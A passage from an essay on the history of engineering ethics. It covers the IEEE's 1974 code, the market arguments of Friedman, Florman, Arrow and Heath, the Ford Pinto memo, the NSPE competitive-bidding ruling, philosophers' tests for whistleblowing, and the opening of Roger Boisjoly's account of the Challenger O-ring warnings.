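The BART case was only one reason for the code. The IEEE had by then amended its constitution to include professional activities, and it would have had reason to write a code even without the dismissals. But the people who pressed for a strong code also took up the engineers' cause. Tang and Nieusma give the CSIT and Unger a principal role in creating the code, and credit Unger with proposing and drafting it. Herkert and Andrews, writing about Unger's career, describe a smaller role. They say he contributed to the drafting and disagreed with some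 of the resulting provisions.

The central provision on public safety and disclosure is the first item of Article IV. As Konstantis and Tsakalakis quote it, it requires engineers to protect "the safety, health and welfare of the public" and to "speak out against abuses in these areas affecting the public interest".

The duty to speak out was a large change from the AIEE's code of 1912, because Article IV did not limit whom an engineer could tell. Another provision made loyalty to employers conditional on the rest of the code. Together, they gave an engineer in Hjortsvang's position a basis for going to a director, and possibly further.

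It gave much less guidance on how to do so. NSPE's code at least directed engineers to "the proper authority". Article IV did not specify whether an engineer must first raise the problem with her managers, how sure she must be, or when going to a newspaper is justified. The word "abuses" is also a problem, because it fits a manager who hides a test result better than one who honestly misjudges a design, yet the honest mistake can hurt just as many people. BART's managers would hardly have accepted that their supervision of Westinghouse was an abuse.

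In the same year the Engineers' Council for Professional Development rewrote its own code. Its 1947 canons had asked for "due regard" for safety, and the new text required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The old wording let an engineer consider safety and still put the employer's interest first, which the new wording ruled out. The word "paramount" was not new, but it now appeared in a text that most of the major societies would adopt.

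Luegenbiehl and Davis attribute part of this success to how the Council rearranged its code in revisions up to 1977. It put a few general principles and canons at the front and moved the detail into separate guidelines, so a society could adopt the paramount duty without accepting a long list of rules that might not suit its members. NSPE and the IEEE kept their own codes.

The Council's 1974 canon stated plainly that the public comes first, but it did not itself require an engineer to tell anyone about a danger. Article IV of the IEEE's code, also from 1974, called on engineers to speak out, but they had to infer from another part of the code that this took priority over loyalty to an employer. An engineer whose manager had ignored her warnings would have been better off with both texts.

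### The provision the board left out

Unger had wanted the code to cover more than dangers, and argued in the CSIT newsletter for a provision calling on engineers to direct their skills "toward ends they deem, on balance, to be of positive value to humanity". Tang and Nieusma report that the IEEE's board of directors excluded the provision.

An engineer can satisfy Article IV by making a product safe and objecting if someone else makes it dangerous. Unger's provision would have required her to consider whether the product was worth making at all. The words "on balance" allowed for technologies that do some harm but more good. The words "they deem" left the judgement to each engineer, so one could work on missile guidance, believing it deterred war, while another could refuse.

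American engineering codes had addressed the purposes of engineering work before. Under the 1912 code, engineers were to withdraw from an enterprise of "questionable character", although that phrase suggests fraud more than harm to humanity. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of ASABE, the society of agricultural and biological engineers, still has a milder statement. Alongside the paramount duty to the public, its first principle is that engineers use their knowledge and skill "for the enhancement of human welfare". This describes what the profession is for, but it gives an individual engineer little reason to turn down a particular job, because almost any employer can claim to enhance human welfare. Unger's wording was more demanding because it made the engineer's own opinion the test.

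That was also its main weakness. To show that an engineer had broken the rule, someone would have to show that she privately thought her work was harmful. Two engineers could both obey it and reach opposite conclusions about the same project. Engineers also have no special authority on what is good for humanity.

The board may also have been thinking of employers. Tang and Nieusma describe the IEEE as typically comfortable siding with managers, and a manager has more to fear from staff who are allowed to reject a project's purpose than from staff who report its faults. The provision could also have placed a considerable burden on the institute itself. The CSIT was asking it to support members who suffered for following ethical principles. If Unger's provision had been among those principles, the IEEE might have had to defend an engineer who refused lawful, safe work because she disapproved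 of it, even though her employer could fairly reply that it had hired her to do that work.

The provision still has much in its favor. Societies seldom enforced their codes, so the difficulty of proving a breach mattered less than it would in a law. The provision could have worked as part of the contract between professionals that Luegenbiehl and Davis describe, though probably less well when engineers objected to a project's purpose than when they objected to its dangers. If a relief valve is defective, most competent engineers will agree once they see the data, so a manager will struggle to find a replacement who will accept it. Engineers disagree about weapons or gambling much as everyone else does, so a manager can usually find one willing to do the work.

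The BART case strongly supported a duty to speak out about dangers, which the IEEE adopted, but it had no bearing on the duty that Unger wanted and the board rejected. Hardly anyone thought that a commuter railway was a bad thing to build, and the three engineers wanted it to work.

The omission of Unger's provision matters most where a market works well. A duty to disclose dangers helps buyers get what they think they are paying for, so even someone who trusts markets can welcome it. But Unger's provision would have had engineers question some products that buyers understood and wanted. Under the code the IEEE adopted, an engineer who objects that a safe and popular gambling machine ruins people can cite only the word "welfare", and her employer and its customers will decide whether the machine gets built.

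## The argument over markets and engineers' duties since 1970

Four years before the IEEE adopted its code, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for leaving such decisions to employers and their customers. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, attacked business leaders who spoke of their companies' social responsibilities. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, dates the dispute over these responsibilities to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. Friedman wrote about executives and never mentioned engineers, but his reasoning applies to any employee who can spend a firm's money.

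### Friedman's rule and its exceptions

Friedman argued that an executive works for the people who own the company. His job is to run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If he also has a responsibility to society, he must sometimes act against the owners' interests, for instance by spending more on pollution control than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. Shareholders, customers or employees then pay for this through lower returns, higher prices or lower wages. In Friedman's view, the executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the money, though voters did not elect him to do either.

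Friedman also doubted that executives could do this well. Running a company does not teach them how to curb inflation, or how much the shareholders should sacrifice for it. The shareholders may fire an executive who tries, and customers may leave for a less scrupulous competitor. Some would reply that problems like pollution are too urgent to wait for legislation. Friedman answered that these people had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically.

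By this reasoning, an engineer who quietly specifies a more expensive boiler valve than the law or the firm's interest requires is taxing the firm's owners and customers.

Yet Friedman allowed engineers more freedom than his headline suggests. Elrick and Thies warn against reducing his views to that headline, and note that its exact wording appears only once in his writings. He thought people could follow their consciences at their own expense, for example by refusing to work for a particular corporation, so his argument allows an engineer to resign over a dangerous design. He also required companies to compete "without deception or fraud", but did not say whether a company deceives its customers if it sells a boiler without disclosing that it knows a valve is faulty. And if "ethical custom" includes what a profession expects of its members, an employer who orders engineers to hide a danger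 breaks Friedman's rule as well as the profession's. Friedman never defined "ethical custom", though he probably meant ordinary honesty rather than the codes of engineering societies.

The argument for markets is weakest where it relies on government. In Friedman's ideal market, all cooperation is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits. But a neighbour who breathes a boiler's fumes never agreed to take part. Friedman accepted that politics must deal with some problems of this kind. However, legislators can act only on dangers they know about, and the first people to know usually work for the company responsible.

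### Florman's case for competent work

Samuel Florman, an engineer with a New York construction company and a contributing editor of *Harper's*, made a related argument in *Moral Blueprints*, an essay the magazine published in 1978. He argued that engineers have no right to set society's goals. Just as people think everyone should be able to get a lawyer or a doctor, Florman thought every legitimate business, government agency and citizens' group should be able to get expert engineering advice. Engineers would therefore sometimes work, within the limits of conscience, for causes they did not believe in. In his view, their main duty to the public is to do competent and conscientious work, while citizens decide through markets, law and politics what they want built.

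Florman gives further reasons in his books, many of them reprinted in *Sampler*. Engineers had put their faith in "efficiency" and "progress" for a century, and he feared that "social responsibility" would become another such slogan. He also thought that people who asked engineers to steer technology overestimated the power of engineers, who "do not make the laws" and "do not have the money". And he doubted that the public puts safety first. Engineers can easily add safety features, he argued, but these cost money. Their work would be simpler if their fellow citizens asked for safety at any price, but "the people do not say this".

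That last remark is a serious objection to the public-safety clause. Someone who knowingly buys a cheaper, slightly less safe car has not asked an engineer to hold safety paramount.

Florman relied on laws and regulations at least as much as on competition, and he did not advocate free markets in general. *Acute Analysis, Flawed Prescriptions*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that his analysis went wrong on public policy, beginning with his defence of the Army Corps of Engineers. He also wanted engineers to be honourable and courageous, but wrote that "a system that relies upon heroism is neither stable nor efficient". Robert Bruder had said much the same after BART dismissed him, but he wanted employers to stop punishing engineers who spoke up. Florman hoped for rules good enough that engineers would seldom need to speak up.

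The fact that nobody elected engineers is a strong objection to the provision on humanity's good that Unger proposed and the IEEE's board excluded in 1974, but a weak objection to disclosure. Florman was right that engineers have little money or authority, but they often have information that nobody else has. An engineer who tells a regulator about a faulty valve leaves the decision to people whom the public has authorised to make it, whereas keeping quiet helps decide, without anyone's vote, that strangers should run the risk.

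### Arrow's economic case for a code

Kenneth Arrow, who had shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972, published *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency* the following year. He accepted that firms seeking profit under competition often serve the public well, but argued that they do not when they harm people outside the transaction, such as by polluting, or when buyers know less than the firm about the quality and safety of what it sells.

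Arrow compared several remedies. Regulators can set standards, but general rules fit particular cases badly and take time to write. Taxes suit a harm that officials can measure, such as smoke, better than a hidden defect. Lawsuits are expensive and come after the injury. An ethical code is another possibility. If buyers can rely on sellers to be honest about what they know, both sides gain from deals that suspicion would have prevented. Medicine is the familiar example, because patients can seldom judge a treatment and depend on the doctor not to exploit their ignorance.

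The idea recurs in Arrow's other work. In a passage that Quotewise's *Kenneth Arrow* reproduces, he suggested that moral codes are "reactions of society to compensate for market failures". Without some trust in each other's word, people would have to arrange costly guarantees and would give up many chances to cooperate. *Information and Economic Behavior* (Arrow, 1973), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, also treated the development of ethical codes as part of the economics of information.

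Friedman saw a duty to society as a cost to somebody in the market. Arrow replied that a duty of honesty can create value, because buyers who trust what they are told will pay for quality they cannot see. Someone who supports markets because they produce good outcomes therefore has a reason to want a code of ethics.

But Arrow did not expect much from codes. A seller gains most by breaking a code that everyone else keeps, because buyers then trust him without good reason. A code survives only if most of the trade accepts it and something, such as a professional body or fear of disgrace, holds people to it. He thought codes should be limited in scope and not replace regulation, taxes or lawsuits. Cato, in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, adds that Arrow expected public policies and social norms to influence each other. If so, a law against hiding defects might also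 make engineers more willing to reveal them.

### A $5 repair

An invented example shows how much disclosure can matter. A company is about to sell one million heaters. A safer part would cost $5 per heater, or $5 million in all, and would prevent 100 injuries. Each injury does $200,000 of harm, or $20 million in total. The safer part is worth adding because it costs a quarter as much as the harm it prevents.

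The company instead weighs the $5 million against the part of the harm it expects to bear itself, mainly through damages.

| Share of the harm the company expects to pay | Cost of leaving the defect | Cost of the repair | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $5 million | Leaving the defect |
| 25% | $5 million | $5 million | No difference |
| 40% | $8 million | $5 million | Repairing it |
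| 100% | $20 million | $5 million | Repairing it |

A company that cares only about profit makes a repair when its expected share of the harm exceeds the cost of the repair divided by the total harm. Here that threshold is $5 million divided by $20 million, or 25 percent. If the company's share is 10 percent, it saves $3 million by leaving the defect, and society as a whole is $15 million worse off.

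Disclosure can push the share above 25 percent in several ways. If only ten of the hundred victims would have traced their injuries to the heater, an engineer's test results may enable forty to win damages. Buyers may also go elsewhere. If the company earns $100 on each heater, losing 4 percent of its sales costs it $4 million. Together with the original $2 million in damages, that is more than the cost of the repair. A regulator who learns of the defect can also order the repair.

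The company may respond before anyone discloses anything. Suppose it expects to bear 10 percent of the harm if the defect stays secret and 60 percent if an engineer reveals it. If the probability of disclosure is *p*, the company's expected share is 0.10 + 0.50*p*, which exceeds 0.25 once *p* is greater than 30 percent. If five engineers know about the defect and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks reaches 30 percent when each is only about 7 percent likely to do so. Luegenbiehl and Davis's contract between professionals works only if engineers in general keep to it, but disclosure can work with far fewer. The five would not decide independently in practice, however, since one threat from a manager could silence them all, and a company that feared disclosure might show the test results to fewer engineers.

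If the engineer has misread the tests, the warning costs the company the same sales over a defect that does not exist.

Now suppose that the heaters do not harm their buyers, but their fumes make people in neighbouring flats ill. The victims cannot prove which of many heaters was responsible, and most buyers will not pay $5 more to protect their neighbours. Even if the engineer published every test result, the company might still expect to pay almost nothing in damages. The market alone will not lead the company to fit the safer part, though publication could lead legislators to require it or shame the company into fitting it.

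If the safer part cost $25 a heater, the figures would favour the company, because the repair would cost $25 million and prevent $20 million of harm. Engineers who held safety paramount in the most literal sense would still have to insist on the repair, and Florman's readers might fairly question their authority to do so.

### What the Ford Pinto memo was for

In 1973, Ford's staff made a calculation, later notorious, that compared the cost of reducing fuel leaks with the value of preventing fires. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the figures.

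| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The Ford memo behind the usual story of the Pinto analysed rollovers in American vehicles generally, according to the law professor Gary Schwartz, whose findings WardsAuto reports. The heading that Mother Jones printed also refers to the "Static Rollover Test". In the usual story, Ford calculated that paying the families of dead Pinto drivers would be cheaper than making the car safe, and chose to let them die. But the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions, and the memo did not deal with Ford's liability to victims.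 Ford wrote it for federal regulators as part of its case against a proposed safety standard, and put a price on life because the regulators did so themselves.

Ford's memo compared the cost of the repair with the cost of all the harm, whoever bore it, although Ford is usually accused of counting only its own share. Even then, the memo put the cost of the repair at nearly three times that of the harm. A public-spirited regulator would make the same comparison, though not necessarily with the same figures.

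The correction does not show that the Pinto was safe. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* quotes a *New York Times* report that Ford had vigorously defended the car's fuel system for months before recalling 1.5 million of its small cars to reduce the risk of fire in rear-end crashes. Ford told the regulators it would fit a longer fuel filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield in front of the tank, and the memo's $11 figure was not an estimate for that repair.

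Read correctly, the memo is still useful evidence about the market argument, because it shows a company taking part in the political process that Friedman and Florman would leave such questions to. The memo's result depended on figures that outsiders would have struggled to check. With the other figures unchanged, the standard's benefits would have exceeded its costs if the modification had cost less than about $4 a vehicle, or if the regulators had valued a life at more than about $690,000. A company's engineers know the cost of the modification, but a regulator may not, so hidden information can be as much of a problem for a regulator as for a buyer. The memo alone does not show whether $11 was a fair estimate.

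### Heath and the purpose of competition

The philosopher Joseph Heath later developed reasoning like Arrow's into a general account of business ethics, the market failures approach, and collected his papers on it in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Heath argues that society tolerates firms competing for profit because, under the right conditions, competition moves resources to where people value them most. A firm that profits from a better or cheaper product serves that purpose, but one that profits because buyers cannot see a defect, or because strangers bear the cost, is exploiting a market failure, even if it breaks no law.

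Heath concludes that firms should reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, limit the costs they impose on outsiders, and not oppose regulation meant to correct market failures.

Heath and Friedman both start from the value of competition, but they disagree about what a firm should do when the law has a gap. Friedman's executive waits for the legislature to act, while Heath's fits the $5 part even if the company would never have to pay for the injuries. The heater's fumes show the difference most clearly, because in that case Friedman's mechanisms give the company no reason to act.

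Ford's memo is harder to judge by Heath's rules. Ford was opposing a safety regulation, which seems to break them. But if the standard really did cost nearly three times what it saved, it would have wasted resources, and Heath's own reasons for valuing competition would count against it. Whether Ford broke the rules again depends on whether its figures were honest.

Heath's approach has limits. A firm that fits a safer part which buyers cannot see may lose business to rivals that do not. Correcting one market failure can also make another worse. For example, a monopolist already produces too little, and making it pay for its pollution may lead it to cut output further, harming customers more than the cleaner air helps. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the general result in 1956, and because of it a manager cannot always tell which action brings the market closer to the ideal.

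The approach also treats people's wants largely as given, so the maker of a safe and popular gambling machine has no market failure to avoid. Heath's theory gives engineers good reasons to reveal dangers and protect bystanders, but hardly any reason to ask whether a product should be made.

### The ban on competitive bidding

Arrow gave professions an economic reason to have a code of ethics. A profession can also use that kind of reason to protect its own income, and NSPE, the licensed engineers' society, was accused of doing so over a rule in its 1964 code.

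Section 11(c) forbade engineers to submit any price that would let a client compare engineers before choosing one. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If they failed to agree, the client could start again with another engineer. If a client asked for a price earlier, the engineer had to try to get the procedure changed or else withdraw.

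ASCE, the civil engineers' society, had a similar ban and enforced it. Hoke reports that it expelled or suspended some 14 members, in a case concluded in 1954, for bidding on price for a contract with South Carolina's highway department. Engineering societies seldom disciplined anyone, so it is telling that ASCE punished members for offering to charge less. In 1971 the Justice Department ordered ASCE to hand over its documents on the ban, and the next year it sued NSPE.

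NSPE admitted the facts and argued that the ban protected the public. Its defence had some merit. Finding the most economical safe structure takes a lot of expensive calculation and testing, while an engineer can design a wasteful one quickly. If engineers have to win work by charging the least, they will do less of this calculation and testing. Clients will then lose more on concrete and steel than they save on fees, and some structures may be unsafe. According to figures in the case, fees were about 5 percent of construction costs, while engineers' decisions determined 50 to 80 percent of them. On a $100 million project, cutting the fee by a fifth would save the client $1 million, but a design that wasted 2 percent of the remaining $95 million would cost $1.9 million.

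NSPE also argued that an engineer often cannot specify a job until he has planned it at length with the client, so an early price can only be a guess. The appeals court recorded this argument in *U.S. v. National Soc. of Professional Engineers* in 1977.

This argument depended on hidden information, because the client can see the fee but not the care that goes into the design.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the defence

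In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that the society's ban on competitive bidding violated the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements in restraint of trade. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell a defective product and that bids on engineering projects might be imprecise, but he held that a court could not consider these as reasons to uphold the ban.

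Under the rule of reason, courts judge many agreements between competitors by whether they promote or suppress competition. Stevens explained that, despite its name, the rule does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. Congress had already settled the question of whether competition is good for the public by passing the Act, and an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that the Court relied on this principle again in 2021, when it rejected the argument that limits on education-related payments to college athletes were essential to amateur sport.

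Stevens came close to writing the market assumption into law. He wrote that the Act reflects legislators' judgement that competition will eventually produce better goods and services as well as lower prices. In his view, competition benefits "quality, service, safety, and durability". He accepted that there might be exceptions, but said that the law does not let judges look for them. He reasoned that if danger to the public were an excuse, makers of cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts could all claim it, and the Act would have little effect.

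The trial court made no finding on whether bidding had led to bad or dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that no such finding was needed. The ruling concerns what judges should presume when competitors agree not to compete. NSPE's prediction remained untested, and none of this shows that competition makes engineering safe.

There were reasons to doubt NSPE's version anyway. The ban covered even simple jobs and expert clients. NSPE had allowed members to bid abroad until 1968 where local practice required it, and from 1972 it permitted price quotations for research and development projects. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, noted that the ban applied even when a client gave several engineers complete information about the job. Making clients approach engineers one at a time made it harder for them to compare prices and did little to prevent uninformed bids. NSPE could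 instead have required engineers to study a job before quoting for it.

After the ruling, NSPE deleted section 11(c) and removed the words "by competitive bidding" from the opening of section 11. The trial court's order, as narrowed on appeal, barred the society from issuing any official opinion or guideline stating or implying that competitive bidding is unethical. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from that part of the order. He agreed that NSPE's ban on competitive bidding was unlawful but argued that the First Amendment protected its right to say in its code that such bidding was wrong. The majority replied that an order against price fixing also restricts what business people may say to each other, and that NSPE could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

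### The advertising settlement of 1993

NSPE's advertising rules met similar trouble. Like the civil engineers in 1914, the society disapproved of self-praise. One version of its rule, which NSPE has reproduced, banned misleading statements but also any opinion on the quality of an engineer's services, "showmanship, puffery, or self-laudation", slogans and jingles.

The Federal Trade Commission charged that NSPE was restricting truthful advertising. In 1993 it gave final approval to a settlement that bars the society from restricting advertising that is truthful and not deceptive. NSPE deleted the restrictive wording, and its Board of Ethical Review revoked two opinions from the 1980s that had treated aggressive advertising as a breach of the code. The board now asks whether an advertisement is truthful, not misleading and in compliance with state registration law, and no longer considers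 whether it is dignified.

On Arrow's reasoning this was an improvement. A ban on misleading claims helps clients who cannot judge engineering for themselves, whereas a ban on any claim about quality leaves them with less information and protects established firms whose names they already know.

### What the ruling leaves open

The 1978 ruling forbids private competitors from restraining competition among themselves on the ground that competition harms the public. It does not require anyone to bid or to choose the cheapest engineer. In *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, Quinn (1980) explained to fellow practitioners that NSPE could no longer prohibit bidding, but that they remained free not to bid. A client may put quality above price, and an engineer may decline to name a fee before understanding the job, as long as each decides independently.

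Legislators may go further than a society of engineers because they answer to voters, as Friedman would have wanted. In the Brooks Act, Congress told federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like the one NSPE had defended. NSPE cited the act as proof that its ban was reasonable. Stevens answered that one buyer's decision not to choose on price does not entitle sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer.

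Public regulation is harder to distinguish from private restraint when practising professionals run the regulator. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in a case about North Carolina's dental board, that a licensing board controlled by active members of the trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. NSPE objected that the decision would have a "chilling effect" on the boards that license engineers. Its concern is understandable, because those boards give the public-safety clause legal force, but a board of practitioners can restrict competition just as a professional society can.

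The 1978 ruling does not prevent a code from requiring engineers to disclose dangers, which is the kind of code that Arrow's argument best supports. Stevens called professional deception "a proper subject of an ethical canon", and accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition. The bidding ban withheld the price from clients, whereas disclosing a danger, such as a valve that sticks, gives them more information to compare.

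A code that requires engineers to refuse dangerous work is a less certain case. If every engineer refuses to approve the cheap valve, boilers cost more and buyers lose an option some might have chosen. This is a side effect of protecting people, and the engineers do not profit from it as they did from the bidding ban. But Blackmun worried that the majority had left too little room for ethical rules that are worth having even though they reduce competition. A similar doubt now applies to possible agreements among AI companies to slow down.

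## When an engineer must report: the philosophers' tests and the Challenger case

The codes of the 1970s required engineers to put the public first but did not specify how serious a danger must be, or how strong the evidence for it, before an engineer must risk her job to report it. Philosophers began proposing tests for this in the early 1980s, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 became the case to which they applied them.

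### De George's conditions

Richard De George, a philosopher who worked on business ethics, published the best-known test in 1981, in a paper about the Ford Pinto. He offered it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations who know something about the safety of a product. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passage, which sets out five conditions:

1. The harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable".
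2. The engineer has made her concerns known to her superiors.
3. Having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

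An engineer may go public if the harm is serious and she has tried everyone inside the company. She has a duty to do so only if she also has the documents and strong evidence that publicity will work. By this test, the BART engineers were still using internal channels when they took their doubts to a director.

The requirements of proof and likely success seem to excuse almost everyone. The employer usually owns the documents an engineer would need as proof, and managers have often declined to pay for the experiment that would settle the matter. Whether publicity works depends on editors, regulators and legislators she has never met. Suppose she thinks a warning has a 20 percent chance of preventing an accident that would kill seven people. The warning would save 1.4 lives on average, but under De George's test she has no duty to give it, because she lacks strong evidence that it will succeed.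 A company can also make the duty less likely to arise by keeping poor records or cultivating friendly regulators.

The test does further harm if engineers generally adopt it. A company may repair a defect only because it expects disclosure, as with the heater and its $5 part. An engineer who speaks up even when a particular warning may fail helps maintain that expectation. If engineers speak up only when they are confident of success, companies have less reason to fear disclosure, and more defects stay hidden.

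De George's defenders can reply that his test still allows an engineer with thin evidence to go public, and only spares her from blame if she doesn't. It is a lot to ask someone to wreck her career for a warning that nobody will heed, and false alarms harm companies, their workers and their customers. These points support the demand for evidence better than the demand for success. The demand for success is easier to accept if it requires only good reason to expect success, though it still makes an engineer's duty depend on how well other people do theirs.

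The engineering codes were more demanding. In its 1961 transit case, NSPE's board told the manager to go to the client and the authorities, and it did not first ask whether they would listen.

### Davis's complicity account

Michael Davis, the co-author of *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, thought that De George had the wrong kind of duty in mind. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that what he called the standard theory does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. He had three puzzles in particular:

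- **Burden.** The standard theory treats whistleblowing much like rescuing a stranger, which people must do when it costs them little. Whistleblowing usually costs a great deal, so on this theory it should rarely be a duty.
- **Missing harm.** Some admired whistleblowers reveal a wrong that threatens no serious injury, or one whose damage is already done.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of, and often have little reason to expect that they will.

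Davis proposed that the duty comes from the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. She must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. She must also have good grounds for believing these things, and they must be true. She can have this duty even if speaking will not prevent any harm.

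This deals with the puzzles well. The duty to stay out of a wrong holds even when refusing to take part would bring personal harm serious enough to excuse someone from a rescue. A man on a riverbank need not risk drowning to save a stranger, but he may not help hold the stranger under, even if his boss will fire him for refusing. The duty also covers frauds and cover-ups that injure nobody, and it still applies when the wrongdoer is likely to win.

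The account has trouble with engineers who discover a problem they had no part in. An engineer in another department who finds forged test results for the boiler valve isn't complicit, because she contributed nothing to the boiler, but her silence may be just as deadly as the designer's. NSPE's 1964 code did cover engineers in her position. The account also has trouble with resignation, because if the point is to stop contributing, a designer could seemingly meet her obligation by leaving quietly while the boiler stays on sale. Davis can answer that her finished drawings still contribute after she leaves, but that answer works less well for someone whose part was small or easily replaced.

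Honest mistakes are also a problem, as they were for the word "abuses" in the IEEE's Article IV. If managers have merely misread a test result, there is no wrongdoing for an engineer to be complicit in.

In *On complicity theory*, Kline objects that Davis cannot explain why the public supports whistleblowers even when they may damage a company. The objection is fair, because strangers have little reason to be grateful to someone for avoiding her own complicity in wrongdoing, and seem to admire whistleblowers for protecting other people. Kline also thinks the puzzles come from misreading the standard theory and the famous cases, including Challenger.

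The two accounts don't strictly exclude each other. An engineer could owe the public a warning because she can prevent a disaster, because she helped cause it, or for both reasons.

### Ladd's objection to codes

Neither test needs a professional code, and the philosopher John Ladd argued in 1980 that it was confused to look for one. In his view, people arrive at ethical principles by thinking and arguing for themselves, so a professional society cannot settle them by decree. Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, quotes his claim that imposing principles "in the guise of ethics contradicts the notion of ethics itself". The code a society adopts may be a useful rulebook, but an engineer who reports a faulty valve only because a rule tells her to is obeying an authority rather than making an ethical judgement.

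Lichtenberg replies that we often care more about what people do than why they do it. Laws against murder restrict people's autonomy, but nobody thinks that is a good objection to them. If the word "ethics" is the problem, the societies could call their documents codes of conduct without losing anything. A code also creates only a presumption in favour of complying, so someone who thinks a provision is wrong can refuse openly and give reasons.

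She also says that a code can help people who already have a conscience. People often go wrong because they have never described to themselves what they are doing. A professor who makes passes at students may not think of it as an abuse of his position until a rule describes it that way. The rule has to be specific to have this effect. The American Medical Association once told doctors only that "sexual misconduct" was unethical, which let each doctor assume that his own conduct was something else. The later version stated that sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship is misconduct.

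Lichtenberg shows that codes can be useful, but an engineer might still ask why a committee's rule should bind her when her own judgement differs. Davis answered in a 1991 article with the idea of a "contract between professionals", which he and Luegenbiehl also presented to engineering students. On this view a code is an agreement among engineers about what each may expect of the others, so Ladd was wrong to see it as a decree. The agreement doesn't have to be signed. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare the obligation to one that courts imply in law, based on what it is fair to ask of someone who has taken a benefit. Someone who presents herself as an engineer benefits from the trust that other engineers have earned. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the profession as rejecting the excuse "I didn't promise", because claiming to be an engineer was commitment enough.

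### Two engineers and one signature

The table shows how such an agreement could work. An employer wants an engineer's signature on the boiler with the sticking valve, and either of its two engineers, Ann and Ben, could sign. If neither does, the employer has to fix the valve. The numbers rank the results for each engineer, and higher is better.

| | Ben refuses | Ben signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann refuses** | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 2 |
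| **Ann signs** | Ann 2, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If both refuse, they keep their jobs and the boiler is safe. If Ann refuses alone, she loses her job and the dangerous boiler goes on sale anyway. An engineer who signs alone pleases the employer but feels guilty about the valve. If both sign, they share the guilt and neither gains special favour.

Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. If he signs, she gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. If he refuses, she gets 2 by signing and 3 by refusing. Let *r* be the probability that Ben refuses. Refusing is then worth 3*r* to Ann, and signing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, so refusing is better when *r* is more than one half. Two decent engineers can therefore both sign because each doubts that the other will refuse. A code that makes each of them think the other will probably refuse can change the outcome without any penalty,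 so Davis's argument does not depend on the societies enforcing their codes.

However, the agreement needs the support of enough engineers. If the employer can ask ten engineers and each independently has a 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 60 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, it falls to about 11 percent.

If the rewards for signing are large, the rule works only if breaches also come to light. Suppose that signing while the other refuses brings a promotion and is worth 4 points instead of 2. Ann now does better by one point if she signs, whatever Ben does, so trusting Ben no longer helps. She needs to face a penalty for signing, such as losing the respect of other engineers. If that loss would take away 4 points, the chance that they find out must be more than 25 percent. Lichtenberg's example of such a rule is a ban on certain kinds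 of advertising. Everyone can see who has broken that ban, but a signature on a valve drawing stays in a company's files.

The example of advertising also points to a danger in Davis's argument. The same table applies if engineers agree to refuse to bid on price instead of refusing to sign, and the Supreme Court struck down that kind of agreement in 1978. The table shows how engineers can gain by keeping to an agreement, but whether the public also gains depends on what they have agreed to do.

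### Boisjoly's warnings

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. It made them in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that this design let Thiokol build the boosters two thousand miles from the launch site cheaply enough to underbid its competitors. If hot gas got past the rings in flight, the shuttle could explode.

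Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the story in a talk at MIT a year after the accident. The talk was later published as *Ethical Decisions* (Boisjoly, 1987). He was one of the main participants and was angry, but he reproduced many of the memos and charts.

Boisjoly recounts in *Pre-Disaster Background* that he inspected the boosters after a flight in January 1985 and found that gas had blown past the primary seals in two joints and blackened the grease behind them. The seals on that flight had been at about 53°F, which made it the coldest launch so far. He told NASA's reviewers that he blamed the cold. NASA managers had him soften this for the higher boards, and their final chart listed the condition as "acceptable".

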